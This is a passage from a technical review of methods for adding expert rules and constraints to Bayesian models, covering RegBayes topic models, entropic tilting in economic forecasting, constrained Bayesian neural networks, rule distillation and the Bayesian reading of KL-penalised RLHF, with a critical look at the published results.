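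Mei and colleagues can't compute this exact solution for a topic model, so they use a mean-field approximation that treats the switch and the topics as independent. They write that the switch then depends both on how well the beliefs agree and on the gap between the model and the target. The gap adds λ(E_q[ψ] − b) to the log-odds that the rule is on. This term is negative while the model falls short of the target and zero once the model reaches it, however much the topics had to change. The data can therefore make a rule less likely to be on only while the model falls short of its target. Once a rule is off, its weight practically stops changing, so the result may also depend on the order of the updates.

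### Do the rules improve a topic model?

In their first experiments, Mei and colleagues left out the switch and treated every rule as reliable by setting b to 1. They compared the basic method with an ordinary topic model and with Fold·all, which Andrzejewski, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *A Framework for Incorporating General Domain Knowledge into Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. Fold·all also accepts rules in first-order logic, but it finds a MAP estimate and the user sets the weight of each rule by hand. This makes it the closest method in these experiments to penalty-based training.

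There were four collections of documents, with the rules that Fold·all's developers had used:

- COMP: 5,000 newsgroup posts about computers, with 8 seed rules
- CON: 2,740 documents from the US House of Representatives, with 5 rules that assign words to topics, two of them only in certain documents
- POL: 2,000 film reviews, with one cannot-link rule
- HDG: 24,073 abstracts of biomedical papers, with 20 rules from biologists

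The quality measure was perplexity on documents held out from training. A perplexity of 1,500 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 1,500 equally likely words, so lower is better. The rules affected the topics during training but were not used in testing.

| Collection | Perplexity: no rules | Perplexity: Fold·all | Perplexity: RegBayes | Rules satisfied: no rules | Rules satisfied: Fold·all | Rules satisfied: RegBayes |
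| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMP | 1531 | 1537 | 1463 | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| CON | 1206 | 1535 | 1216 | 7% | 67% | 70% |
| POL | 3218 | 3220 | 3176 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HDG | 940 | 973 | 885 | 60% | 95% | 96% |

RegBayes had the lowest perplexity on three of the four collections. On CON the model without rules did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fold·all satisfied about as many rules as RegBayes but never improved on the model without rules, and on CON its perplexity was 27% higher.

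The POL row makes me doubt how much of this improvement is due to the rules. The model without rules already satisfied the only rule there, so the rule's weight should be close to zero and the posterior should hardly change, yet perplexity still fell by 42 points. The likely reason is that Mei and colleagues fitted the ordinary model by Gibbs sampling and their own by a variational method. The gains on COMP and HDG are proportionally larger (4% and 6%, compared with 1% on POL), so the rules probably did help there, but by less than the table suggests.

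The comparison with Fold·all has the same problem. The two methods differ in how they set the weights, whether they keep a distribution over topics or a single estimate, and which algorithm they use. A penalty method with well-tuned weights might have done much better on CON.

An ordinary topic model numbers its topics arbitrarily, so it can satisfy a rule that puts a word in topic 3 only by luck. Its 0% satisfaction on COMP therefore doesn't mean that it failed to group the right words together. RegBayes reached only 70% satisfaction on CON when the target was 100%, even though C was 1,000,000, which makes the constraints nearly hard. Either the rules conflict with one another or the approximate algorithm didn't find the constrained solution.

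### The test with doubtful rules

To test the switch, Mei and colleagues wrote one questionable rule for each collection and asked 20 volunteers how strongly they believed it, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One rule was that "windows", "mac", "apple", "problem" and five other words belong to the same computing topic. Another was that "human" and "gene" never share a topic in biomedical abstracts.

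| Collection | Mean belief | Rule satisfied, no switch | Rule satisfied, with switch | Perplexity, no switch | Perplexity, with switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMP | 0.50 | 39% | 7% | 1467 | 1446 |
| CON | 0.40 | 49% | 8% | 1228 | 1228 |
| POL | 0.52 | 57% | 9% | 3173 | 3168 |
| HDG | 0.72 | 75% | 95% | 895 | 891 |

Without the switch, the method made each rule hold at about the average rate the volunteers gave. With it, the rules for COMP, CON and POL held less than 10% of the time, so the method had clearly dropped them. Perplexity improved by a significant but small amount on COMP (1.4%) and HDG (0.4%).

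The fourth rule, a cannot-link rule for "human" and "gene", seems to have been off, although Mei and colleagues say that the method kept it. The rule held 95% of the time, but the model for HDG has 50 topics, so any two words will usually have different topics, and a cannot-link rule can hold that often without help. If the rule had been on, the target would have been near 0.72, and the method would have pushed the two words into the same topic more often, as the version without the switch apparently did.

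The clearest result comes from an experiment on 5,000 hotel reviews, half for training and half for testing. The task was to predict each guest's overall rating. Mei and colleagues added the margin constraints from MedLDA and five seed rules, which linked words to topics such as location and service and put positive words in certain topics. They also wrote two grammar rules. The "Not" rule moves an adjective to a separate topic if a negation appears within the four words before it, so that "not clean" doesn't count as praise. The "But" rule does the same to everything before "but" in a sentence.

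| Rule | Mean belief | Probability that the rule is on | Satisfied, no switch | Satisfied, with switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not" | 0.91 | 0.99 | 98% | 100% |
| "But" | 0.56 | 0.00 | 70% | 5% |

The version with the switch also predicted ratings better than the version without it. With only seven rules, it did better than MedLDA and about as well as a model with 15 hand-built word features. Its topics were easier to interpret, although Mei and colleagues judged this themselves by marking which words belonged to which aspect of a hotel. A more objective check used a published list of 2,006 positive words. These words had more weight in the topics meant for praise than in the other topics, even without counting the 19 words that the seed rule had put there.

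### What the switch can't catch

In all these tests, people disagreed about the doubtful rules. None of the tests included a false rule that the volunteers agreed on, which is the more dangerous case. The model treats each belief as a separate piece of evidence, so 20 people who learned the same mistake from the same textbook count 20 times. The closer their stated beliefs are to each other, the more weight the method gives them.

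Agreement can also mislead when none of the volunteers knows whether a rule is true. Suppose all 20 answer 0.5. Because their answers agree perfectly, the switch turns the rule on with a target of 0.5, and the method makes the rule hold in half of all cases. This happens because Mei and colleagues ask for a degree of belief that the rule is true, but the constraint uses it as the proportion of cases in which the rule should hold. A zoologist might be 60% sure that "monkey" always belongs in topic 3, or completely sure that it belongs there 60% of the time. It would be safer to ask for the two numbers separately.

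With only one expert, the switch offers almost no protection against wrong beliefs, because a single answer has no spread. If the only expert is a linguist who wants a verb in every sentence, for example, there are no other answers to compare with hers. The modeller then has to choose the width of the spike by hand, which means deciding in advance how far to trust the linguist.

A better approximation would give the data more weight, but this can also go wrong. In *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning*, Odom, Khot and colleagues study advice in settings where the noise in the data is systematic. If the people who labelled a data set made the same mistake throughout, a correct rule is useful because it conflicts with the data, but a switch that relies on the data would turn the rule off.

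### Checking an expert by the KL cost

This conflict arises when forecasters use entropic tilting to make a model's forecast match a judgement from outside the model, and they have dealt with it for longer. Solving for the multiplier also gives them the minimum KL divergence, so they need no extra computation to check how far the judgement moved the forecast.

Tallman and West interpret this number as the expected log of the Bayes factor in favour of the tilted distribution, if the outcome comes from that distribution. For a forecaster who starts with even odds between the original and tilted forecasts, a divergence of 0.41, as for the coin, corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the tilted one, or a probability of 60%. A divergence of 3 corresponds to 20 to 1, or 95%. So one outcome would hardly distinguish the two forecasts at 0.41, whereas at 3 the expert and the model disagree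 strongly.

The effective sample size gives similar information. In one of Tallman and West's examples, raising the three quartiles of a forecast by 5%, 15% and 20% left an effective sample of about 70% of the original, while raising them by 15%, 25% and 50% left 17%. The reduction also depends on the model. The forecast was for the sum of two quantities, and when these were negatively instead of positively related, the smaller increases left 53%.

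For a judgement about a median, the effective share of the sample is 4P(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to outcomes below the expert's median. This formula helps to interpret the results of Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*. They took the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007 and December 2018 and tilted the staff's main forecast to match the growth figure in each.

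| Scenario | Growth in main forecast | Growth in scenario | Effective share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007: greater housing correction | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.3% |
| 2007: credit crunch | 1.3% | −0.4% | 28.7% |
| 2018: stronger supply side | 2.4% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2018: financial-based recession | 2.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

By the formula, the main forecast in 2007 gave a probability of about 8% to growth below −0.4%, and the credit-crunch scenario raised it to 50%. The recession scenario in 2018 had a starting probability of only about 0.15%. A severe recession followed in 2008, but there was none in 2019. The credit-crunch scenario conflicted with the main forecast far more than the housing-correction scenario did, but it was closer to what happened.

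### A high cost doesn't show who is wrong

Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, tested this more directly. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several economic series from their past values. They tilted its forecasts to match three kinds of outside information: the interest rate implied by futures prices; the Taylor rule, a formula that links interest rates to inflation and economic output; and a standard theory of how consumption relates to investment returns. They measured the distortion by relative numerical efficiency, roughly the share of the sample that remains useful after reweighting.

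| Outside information | Average efficiency | Effect on forecast errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Futures market | 0.75–0.79 | Interest-rate error 61% lower one quarter ahead |
| Taylor rule | About 0.45 | Interest-rate error 32% lower three quarters ahead |
| Consumption theory | 0.04 | Errors about twice as large eight quarters ahead |

On average, the restriction that distorted the model's forecasts most was also the most harmful, but Robertson and colleagues conclude that large distortions "may or may not" go with better forecasts. In September 1994 the futures market and the model disagreed so strongly that half of the simulated forecasts received less than 10% of the weight. Interest rates were rising after several stable years, the model adjusted too slowly, and over 1994 and 1995 its errors were substantially larger than the market's. A switch that discounted judgements causing large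 distortions would have discounted the market's information just when it was most valuable.

Better information about one quantity doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts of others, either. The futures prices made the unemployment forecast about 10% more accurate four quarters ahead, but the inflation forecast about 10% less accurate. The tilt changes the forecasts of other variables through the model's correlations, which may be wrong even if the expert is right.

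The KL divergence is therefore more useful as a warning than as a limit. West (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified*, makes a related point about methods that set a maximum KL divergence in advance and look for the best distribution within that limit. West calls the KL scale "amorphous" at best and prefers to set targets in units that the decision-maker understands. For example, an expert who can defend a growth forecast of −0.4% would struggle to defend a divergence of 0.6.

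When the warning appears, the shape of the tilted distribution can help. Adrian and colleagues found that some of their tilted distributions had two peaks, a sign that the scenario lay where the main forecast had little support. For a scenario with a very low effective sample size, they suggest assessing its full distribution directly instead of tilting the main forecast. An expert's track record can also help. Robertson and colleagues could compare the futures market with the model over 96 months of forecasts. A linguist who offers a single rule has no such record, but a modeller can label a few dozen sentences by hand and count how often the rule holds.

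## How well does it carry over to neural networks?

A rule about "monkey" and topic 3 refers to a part of a topic model that means something to a zoologist, but the weights of a neural network have no such meaning. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the predictions, so nothing an expert knows corresponds to the value of a single weight. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for approximate Bayesian inference, calls formulating a good prior on such weights "virtually impossible".

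A second obstacle is that nobody can exactly compute the posterior of a large Bayesian neural network, which is a distribution over all its weights. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) used only small networks for its network priors because exact inference on larger ones still takes so much computation. A common approximation gives each weight its own mean and variance, so a network with a million weights needs two million numbers.

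Expert constraints on neural networks usually apply to the outputs. Training estimates the violation by drawing a few sets of weights, running each resulting network on a batch of inputs and averaging how badly the outputs break the rule. This estimate can miss rare failures. If a network breaks the rule on 0.1% of inputs, a random batch of 500 will contain no violation about 61% of the time.

### Constraining the outputs of a Bayesian network

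*Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) applies RegBayes to neural networks. Each rule has a violation v(M), which is zero if the network's outputs obey the rule and positive otherwise. For the rule that an output must never fall as an input rises, v(M) measures any downward slope. Other rules can set a permitted range or require a curve to bend in a certain direction.

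The soft version minimises

KL(q‖π) − E_q[log p(D|M)] + C E_q[v(M)]

This is an average penalty, so the exact solution is proportional to π(M) p(D|M) exp(−C v(M)).

The hard version requires E_q[v] to be zero, so every network with nonzero probability under q must obey the rule. Huang and colleagues train towards this with an augmented Lagrangian that gives each rule its own multiplier and squared penalty on E_q[v].

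Training of this kind is itself a penalty method, applied to the parameters of a distribution. In the usual Gaussian approximation, gradient descent adjusts a list of means and variances much as it would adjust the weights of an ordinary network. The approximation also limits how strictly training can enforce a constraint. A Gaussian gives some probability to every setting of the weights, including those that break the rule, so training can bring the average violation close to zero but not all the way.

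### Putting the same rule in the prior

Two years earlier, Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) had put output rules into the prior in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They start from an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights and sample inputs from the region where the rule applies. For each input, they multiply a network's prior probability by a factor that measures how well its output obeys the rule. If the product of these factors is exp(−C v), the posterior is exactly the solution to the soft problem above. Any difference in results would then come from the approximations and from how the modeller chooses C.

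Huang and colleagues object that such a prior has a normalising constant that is often hard to calculate and may not exist. This objection seems weak for rules of this kind. The constant is the same for every network, so standard inference methods don't need it, and it is finite because exp(−C v) is never above 1. A more practical problem is that the number of inputs affects the strength of the rule. With one factor per input, checking 500 inputs instead of 50 makes the exponent about ten times as large, so checking the rule more thoroughly also strengthens it unless the modeller rescales the factors.

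Yang and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records, predicting whether a patient needed treatment for low blood pressure. Under one rule, the model should predict treatment if creatinine and blood urea nitrogen were high and urine output was low. Under the other, it should do so if lactate was high and bicarbonate was low. Across 5,000 inputs sampled from the regions these rules cover, the share of predictions that broke a rule fell from 78.3% to 13.6%. Test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%, while F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.290. With about 69,000 test cases, the fall in accuracy is probably not due to chance, although Yang and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained. They chose rules for regions with little training data, so the test set may contain few cases where the rules could help.

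In another test, the network learned to reproduce the risk ratings that COMPAS, a commercial system, gives to criminal defendants. Without a constraint, it rated 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of the others as high-risk. When a constraint required the predicted risk to match whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, the figures became 33.5% and 30.6%. Nearly all of the change came from rating more of the other defendants as high-risk. The constraint is in effect a second set of labels, so the test shows how a Bayesian neural network handles conflicting data more than how it uses an expert's rule.

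A distribution over networks can represent more than one way of satisfying a constraint. In one small example, the rule prohibited outputs between 1 and 2.5 for a range of inputs, and the data allowed a curve to pass either above or below this gap. The 50 sampled networks included both kinds of curve, whereas a single penalised network could have represented only one. But averaging the sampled networks can break the rule, because the mean of a curve above the gap and a curve below it can lie inside the gap.

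If a rule must never fail, the modeller can also draw networks from the posterior and discard those that break it. In the same example, Yang and colleagues had to discard all 100 networks from an ordinary posterior, but only 4% when they used the constrained prior with the rule checked at five inputs.

### Curves, aircraft and solar panels

Huang and colleagues compared their hard version with the constrained prior on a curve-fitting problem. The rules set a lower and an upper bound on the curve and required it never to fall. The training inputs ran from 0.1 to 0.65 and the test inputs from 0.08 to 1, so the rules had to guide the network where it had no data. The table shows how many of 200 test points broke the upper bound and how many broke the rule against falling. No method broke the lower bound.

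| Method | Weights on the three rules | Above the upper bound | Falling | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints | None | 77 | 0 | 0.232 |
| Constrained prior | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 84 | 0.036 |
| Constrained prior | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 83 | 0.008 |
| Constrained prior | 1, 1, 8 | 67 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Posterior regularisation | 4.4, 14.4, 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

Huang and colleagues chose the weights for the prior by hand, while the augmented Lagrangian method set its weights automatically. Its final weight for the upper bound was 14.4, but none of the six hand-picked settings gave that rule a weight above 2. The prior might have done just as well with the larger weights. The experiment is good evidence for finding weights automatically, but it provides little evidence about whether a rule belongs in the prior or the posterior.

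The first case study used radar tracks of 7,542 landings on one runway at Atlanta's airport in January 2019. The network received 35 seconds of each approach and predicted the last 15. Its soft constraints required the aircraft to descend, apart from small fluctuations, and kept its position, speed and touchdown altitude within plausible ranges. Adding these constraints to the same network reduced violations of the altitude rule from 675 to 454, and lowered the mean squared error by 6% over the whole 15 seconds and by 22% at the final point.

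The constrained network's predictions also became more confident, perhaps too confident. For altitude at the final point, the typical error fell from 0.023 to 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the predicted standard deviation fell from 0.012 to 0.004. That took it from about half the typical error to about a quarter. This standard deviation may leave out measurement noise, and a score for the whole predicted distribution did improve. For a safety-critical forecast, though, it would be worth checking how often the true altitude falls inside the predicted interval.

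The second study predicted the power output of one inverter at a solar plant in Arizona. Operators knew that the inverter cuts its output when its transistors get too hot, and supplied this as a constraint. With 20,698 readings for training and 6,505 for testing, the constraint reduced the mean squared error from 0.0018 to 0.0011 overall and from 0.0037 to 0.0017 at peak hours. The input variables already included a flag for high transistor temperature, so the constraint apparently improved the network's use of an existing input. In both case studies, the only baseline was a Bayesian network without constraints. An ordinary network with the same penalty might have made the same gains.

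### Recent Bayesian networks with expert constraints

Some newer methods build the constraint into the predictions. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, consider rules that fix a weighted sum, such as an energy balance. Suppose a network predicts a total heat of 10 and two components of 6 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The components should add up to the total but fall short by 1. Conditioning on the rule spreads the correction equally, giving 9.67, 6.33 and 3.33. Giving the rule a tolerance, which acts as a noise variance, makes the correction smaller. With a tolerance of 3, the correction closes half the gap.

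Marsh and colleagues learn the tolerance from data, so the data determine how strictly the model applies each rule. They tested this on a simulated lithium-ion battery with a voltage rule and an energy balance. Accuracy was about the same as for an unconstrained Bayesian network, while the median violation fell more than a hundredfold for voltage and more than ten-thousandfold for energy.

The learned tolerances are less convincing. Marsh and colleagues interpret the loose tolerance on the energy balance as a sign that the model had adapted to measurement noise. But the tolerance's distribution hardly moved from the prior (a mean of −1.99 and a standard deviation of 1.00 on the log scale, compared with −2 and 1), so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about this rule from the data. The conditioning formula also implies that a tolerance that loose should close only a small part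 of the gap, which makes the ten-thousandfold improvement hard to explain.

Another approach places priors on the function a network computes, so an expert can describe, for example, how smooth a curve should be. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, say that such priors are still hard to impose, and match them more closely by also training the shape of each unit's response. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, report that standard generative models almost always violate rules that fix a sum. Their method learns the distribution of data conditional on the rule, which guarantees that generated data satisfy it.

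### Learning from a constrained teacher

A modeller can also avoid the posterior over weights. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, keep a single setting of the weights and constrain the distribution over output labels, as Ganchev and colleagues did for hidden labels. At each step, they adjust the network's predictions to follow the rule more closely, creating a "teacher", then train the network, the "student", to match both the true labels and the teacher's predictions. This is a form of distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

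Hu and colleagues' main example was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. Suppose the student gives "The acting is fine but the plot is dull" a 60% probability of being positive, and gives "the plot is dull" only 10%. With their formula and weight, the truth value of the rule is 0.55 if the whole sentence is positive and 0.95 if it is negative. The teacher therefore multiplies the odds of "positive" by exp(−6 × 0.4), or about 0.09, which reduces the probability to 12%. The student then trains towards this answer, and imitating the teacher is given more weight as training continues.

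Hu and colleagues compared several ways to impose this rule on the same network and data. The plain network classified 87.2% of test sentences correctly. Adding a penalty term gave 87.5%, tilting the outputs of the trained network gave 87.9%, the student reached 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. These results favour distillation over a penalty, but the difference is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points with 1,821 test sentences, and random starting weights add further variation.

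*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the main comparison with 100 random starts and reached a different conclusion. Projection here means tilting the outputs at prediction time.

| Method | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, "A but B" sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation only | 87.97% | 82.17% |
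| Projection only | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from applying the rule at prediction time. Distillation hardly moved the rule into the weights. On "A but B" sentences, the average KL divergence between the projected and original predictions was 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 after distillation. Krishna and colleagues didn't repeat the penalty method, so the evidence for its apparent disadvantage still comes from the original figures.

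They also found that better general training could provide much of the rule's benefit. ELMo, word representations from a language model trained on a large amount of text, raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.69% to 86.51% when the networks trained only on labels for whole sentences. Adding the rule to ELMo at prediction time gave 87.20%, which was not a significant improvement. Nine people also rated each sentence. Projection helped mostly with the ambiguous sentences, and it lowered accuracy on those where the raters agreed most strongly.

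A student also can't learn a rule that its architecture can't represent. In another test, Hu and colleagues labelled names of people, places and organisations in text, using rules about which labels could follow each other. The student network chose each word's label largely independently, and the rules raised its F1 score only from 89.55 to 89.80. The teacher, which could choose the labels jointly, reached 91.11.

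### Constraints with learnable parts

Sometimes an expert knows the form of a rule but can't write all of it down. For instance, if a program redraws a photograph of a person in a new pose, the head and legs in the result should match those in a real photograph of that pose. Checking this requires a second network that can recognise body parts from pixels. In *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018) let the expert specify the comparison while training adjusts the second network.

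Hu and colleagues train the constraint by raising the scores of real examples and lowering the scores of the model's own samples, an approach they borrowed from reinforcement learning. The obvious alternative is to adjust the constraint until it gives high scores to samples from the regularised model. This goes wrong early in training, when the samples are poor and the constraint learns to give them high scores.

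In the photograph test, similarity to the true image (1 is a perfect match) was 0.676 for the base model, 0.679 with a fixed constraint and 0.727 with a learned one. Human judges ranked the image from the learned constraint best in 77% of 200 cases. The fixed constraint may have failed because the recogniser had been trained on a different set of images. In a second test, where the model filled gaps in sentences, perplexity fell from 30.3 to 28.7 with the learned constraint, but rose to 31.3 when the constraint was trained on the model's own samples in the most straightforward way.

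These results support learning part of a constraint, but the photograph test doesn't show that posterior regularisation has any advantage over a penalty. The image generator can produce samples but can't calculate their probabilities, so Hu and colleagues had to reverse the KL divergence. They show that the resulting update raises the generator's average score, which is what a direct penalty would do. The tilted distribution still helped to train the constraint, but replacing it with the generator's samples lowered the similarity only from 0.727 to 0.716.

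### Has anyone compared a constrained posterior with a penalised network?

The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024). They use unlabelled data to find a distribution over weights that gives high probability to networks that obey a rule, then use that distribution as the prior for learning from labelled data. They need the rule only while learning the prior, whereas posterior regularisation has to evaluate it throughout training. They could also transfer the prior to a larger network without access to the rule, which might suit a hospital that can't share the patient data behind its rules.

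They tested rules on three tasks. In the digits task, the rule was to ignore the background, which contained a patch whose relationship to the label differed between training and testing. The intensive-care task used clinical rules like those of Yang and colleagues. In the pendulum task, the rule was that the energy of a double pendulum with friction could not increase.

| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: violation | Intensive care: area under the ROC curve | Pendulum: error | Pendulum: violation |
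| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 70.5% | 0.31 | 0.699 | 0.150 | 0.0083 |
| Penalised network | 79.0% | 0.13 | 0.699 | 0.186 | 0.0035 |
| Ensemble of penalised networks | 81.8% | 0.14 | 0.698 | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Bayesian, standard prior | 76.4% | 1.06 | 0.698 | 0.0036 | 0.0319 |
| Bayesian, learned prior | 78.2% | 0.44 | 0.698 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 |

On the digits, the learned prior and the single penalised network were about equally accurate, given standard errors of 0.4 and 1.4 points, but the penalised network obeyed the rule better. The ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, was clearly the most accurate. On the intensive-care task, none of the methods made much difference. An earlier workshop version, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, also described the learned prior as comparable to non-Bayesian approaches.

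The pendulum errors are hard to believe, because the ensemble's error is nearly 600 times smaller than a single penalised network's. If the networks made independent errors, it would take an average of more than 300,000 of them to reduce the error that much. The two figures may use different scales or training settings, so we can't use the pendulum result to decide which method is better.

Sam and colleagues point out that an ensemble takes more computing, because every member has to train with the penalty, while a learned prior, once trained, can supply many networks. However, they didn't give the methods the same amount of computing. The learned prior averaged only three networks on the digits, and in a separate test accuracy kept improving up to about 15 networks, so averaging more could have narrowed the gap.

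None of these studies compares a regularised posterior with a penalised point estimate on the same constraint, data and computing budget. Sam and colleagues suggest that posterior regularisation would perform much like their ensemble, but they didn't test this. The clearest gain from using several constrained networks instead of one is 2.8 points on the digits, but that gain came from the ensemble, in which each network is a penalised point estimate.

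## Where does the same mathematics appear in training language models?

Developers of language models routinely solve a problem of the same form as RegBayes, but with a distribution over answers rather than a network's weights. A language model already provides this distribution, because it gives some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training can tilt the distribution directly, and a developer can bound how often the answers have some property.

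The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Write p(y) for the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, q(y) for the trained model's probability and r(y) for the reward. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

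E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p)

where β sets how much a departure from the original model costs. Dividing by β and changing the sign gives KL(q‖p) − E_q[r(y)]/β. This is the score F(q) that produced Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and r/β in place of the log-likelihood. The solution is therefore a tilted distribution:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose the original model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and B's reward is higher by 1. B's probability rises to 52% with β = 2 and to 83% with β = 0.5.

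### Is this Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the shared formula is more than a coincidence. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and they point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. That is undesirable in a chatbot, which should be able to write more than one story. Reinforcement learning does not inherently preserve variety, whereas a Bayesian update starts from a prior and keeps whatever the evidence doesn't rule out.

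They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence from a target distribution. Reward maximisation without a KL term leads to repetitive text, while methods that minimise such a divergence work well even when they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

This lets a developer distinguish two kinds of failure. The target distribution may poorly describe what people want, or the trained network may poorly approximate the target. Developers can also use the same target with methods that don't change the weights, such as generating several answers and discarding the unacceptable ones.

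The proof is uncontroversial. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to whole sequences of an agent's states and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference. The interpretation is more open to question, because the "evidence" is a reward score, not an observation, and the developer sets its weight by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on such settings.

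They also note that their view doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The tilted formula partly explains this. If the rewards of the original model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the tilted distribution's average reward is higher by exactly s√(2KL). But this result describes the solutions for different values of β and doesn't describe the path that training takes towards one of them.

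In RegBayes, q(M) is a distribution over models, so it can represent uncertainty about which model is right, whereas in RLHF q(y) is a distribution over answers from a single set of weights. If a trained model answers "yes" 70% of the time, we can't tell from that figure whether other weights that fit the training data equally well would mostly answer "no". The reward has the same limitation, because a score of 1 tilts the distribution by the same amount whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. In this respect RLHF is closer to the method of Ganchev and colleagues than to RegBayes.

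Researchers have raised a related objection to treating reinforcement learning as inference in general. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that an agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, and that a popular version of the framework does not do this adequately. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, earlier approximations can be arbitrarily poor and "do not implement genuine statistical inference". The objection matters less when the reward model stays fixed during training, since the language model then has nothing to find out about it, than when developers keep collecting comparisons and have to choose which answers to ask about.

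### A limit of 1%

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer 10% of the time and the developer sets a limit of 1%. The feature is 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 for any other. The odds of an unacceptable answer have to fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, so the multiplier is ln 11, or about 2.40. The KL divergence from the original model is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.071

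Every acceptable answer becomes 1.1 times as probable as before, so their proportions relative to each other don't change.

A limit of zero needs an infinite multiplier, but the KL divergence isn't much larger, at ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. If the developer can reliably recognise unacceptable answers, a simple way to reach this distribution is to discard them and generate again, which takes 1.11 attempts per answer on average.

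For this model, a fixed penalty of 2.40 per unacceptable answer, with β = 1, gives the same result as the 1% limit. For a model that starts with 30% unacceptable answers, the same penalty leaves 3.8%, so the developer would need a larger penalty to meet the limit.

The limit usually applies to the average over many prompts. Suppose half the prompts produce unacceptable answers 2% of the time and the other half 18%, so the average is again 10%. The multiplier that brings the average to 1% reduces the first group's rate to about 0.2% and the second's to about 1.8%, which is still well above the 1% limit.

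### Constraining what share of outputs has a property

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used constraints of this kind on GPT-2, an early language model. They could require every text to be about sport, or require half of the texts to mention a woman. Their method has two stages:

1. Generate many texts from the original model, and find the multipliers at which the reweighted texts match the targets.
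2. Train a network to imitate the resulting tilted distribution. The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't provide a practical way to generate new ones.

These stages resemble Ganchev and colleagues' projection and refitting steps, but Khalifa and colleagues solve for the multipliers only once.

The main test started with a version of GPT-2 trained to write biographies. Only 7.4% of these biographies were about women, and the target was 50%. A separate test set targets for four professions at once.

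| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The shares moved in the right direction, but three of the five fell well short of their targets. This may be partly because the search for the multipliers stopped once the total squared error was below 0.01. With a single target of 50%, that allows the share under the tilted distribution to be as low as 40%. It can't explain science missing its target by 20 points, so the network must also have failed to reproduce the tilted distribution.

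Rewarding individual texts can enforce a condition on the whole collection if training includes a KL penalty. With β = 1, for example, a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman would bring the share of such biographies to 50%. Khalifa and colleagues write that methods that reward individual texts can't enforce this kind of condition, but that is true only without a KL penalty, when the reward would push the share towards 100%. Their method adds a way to find the reward that gives the desired share.

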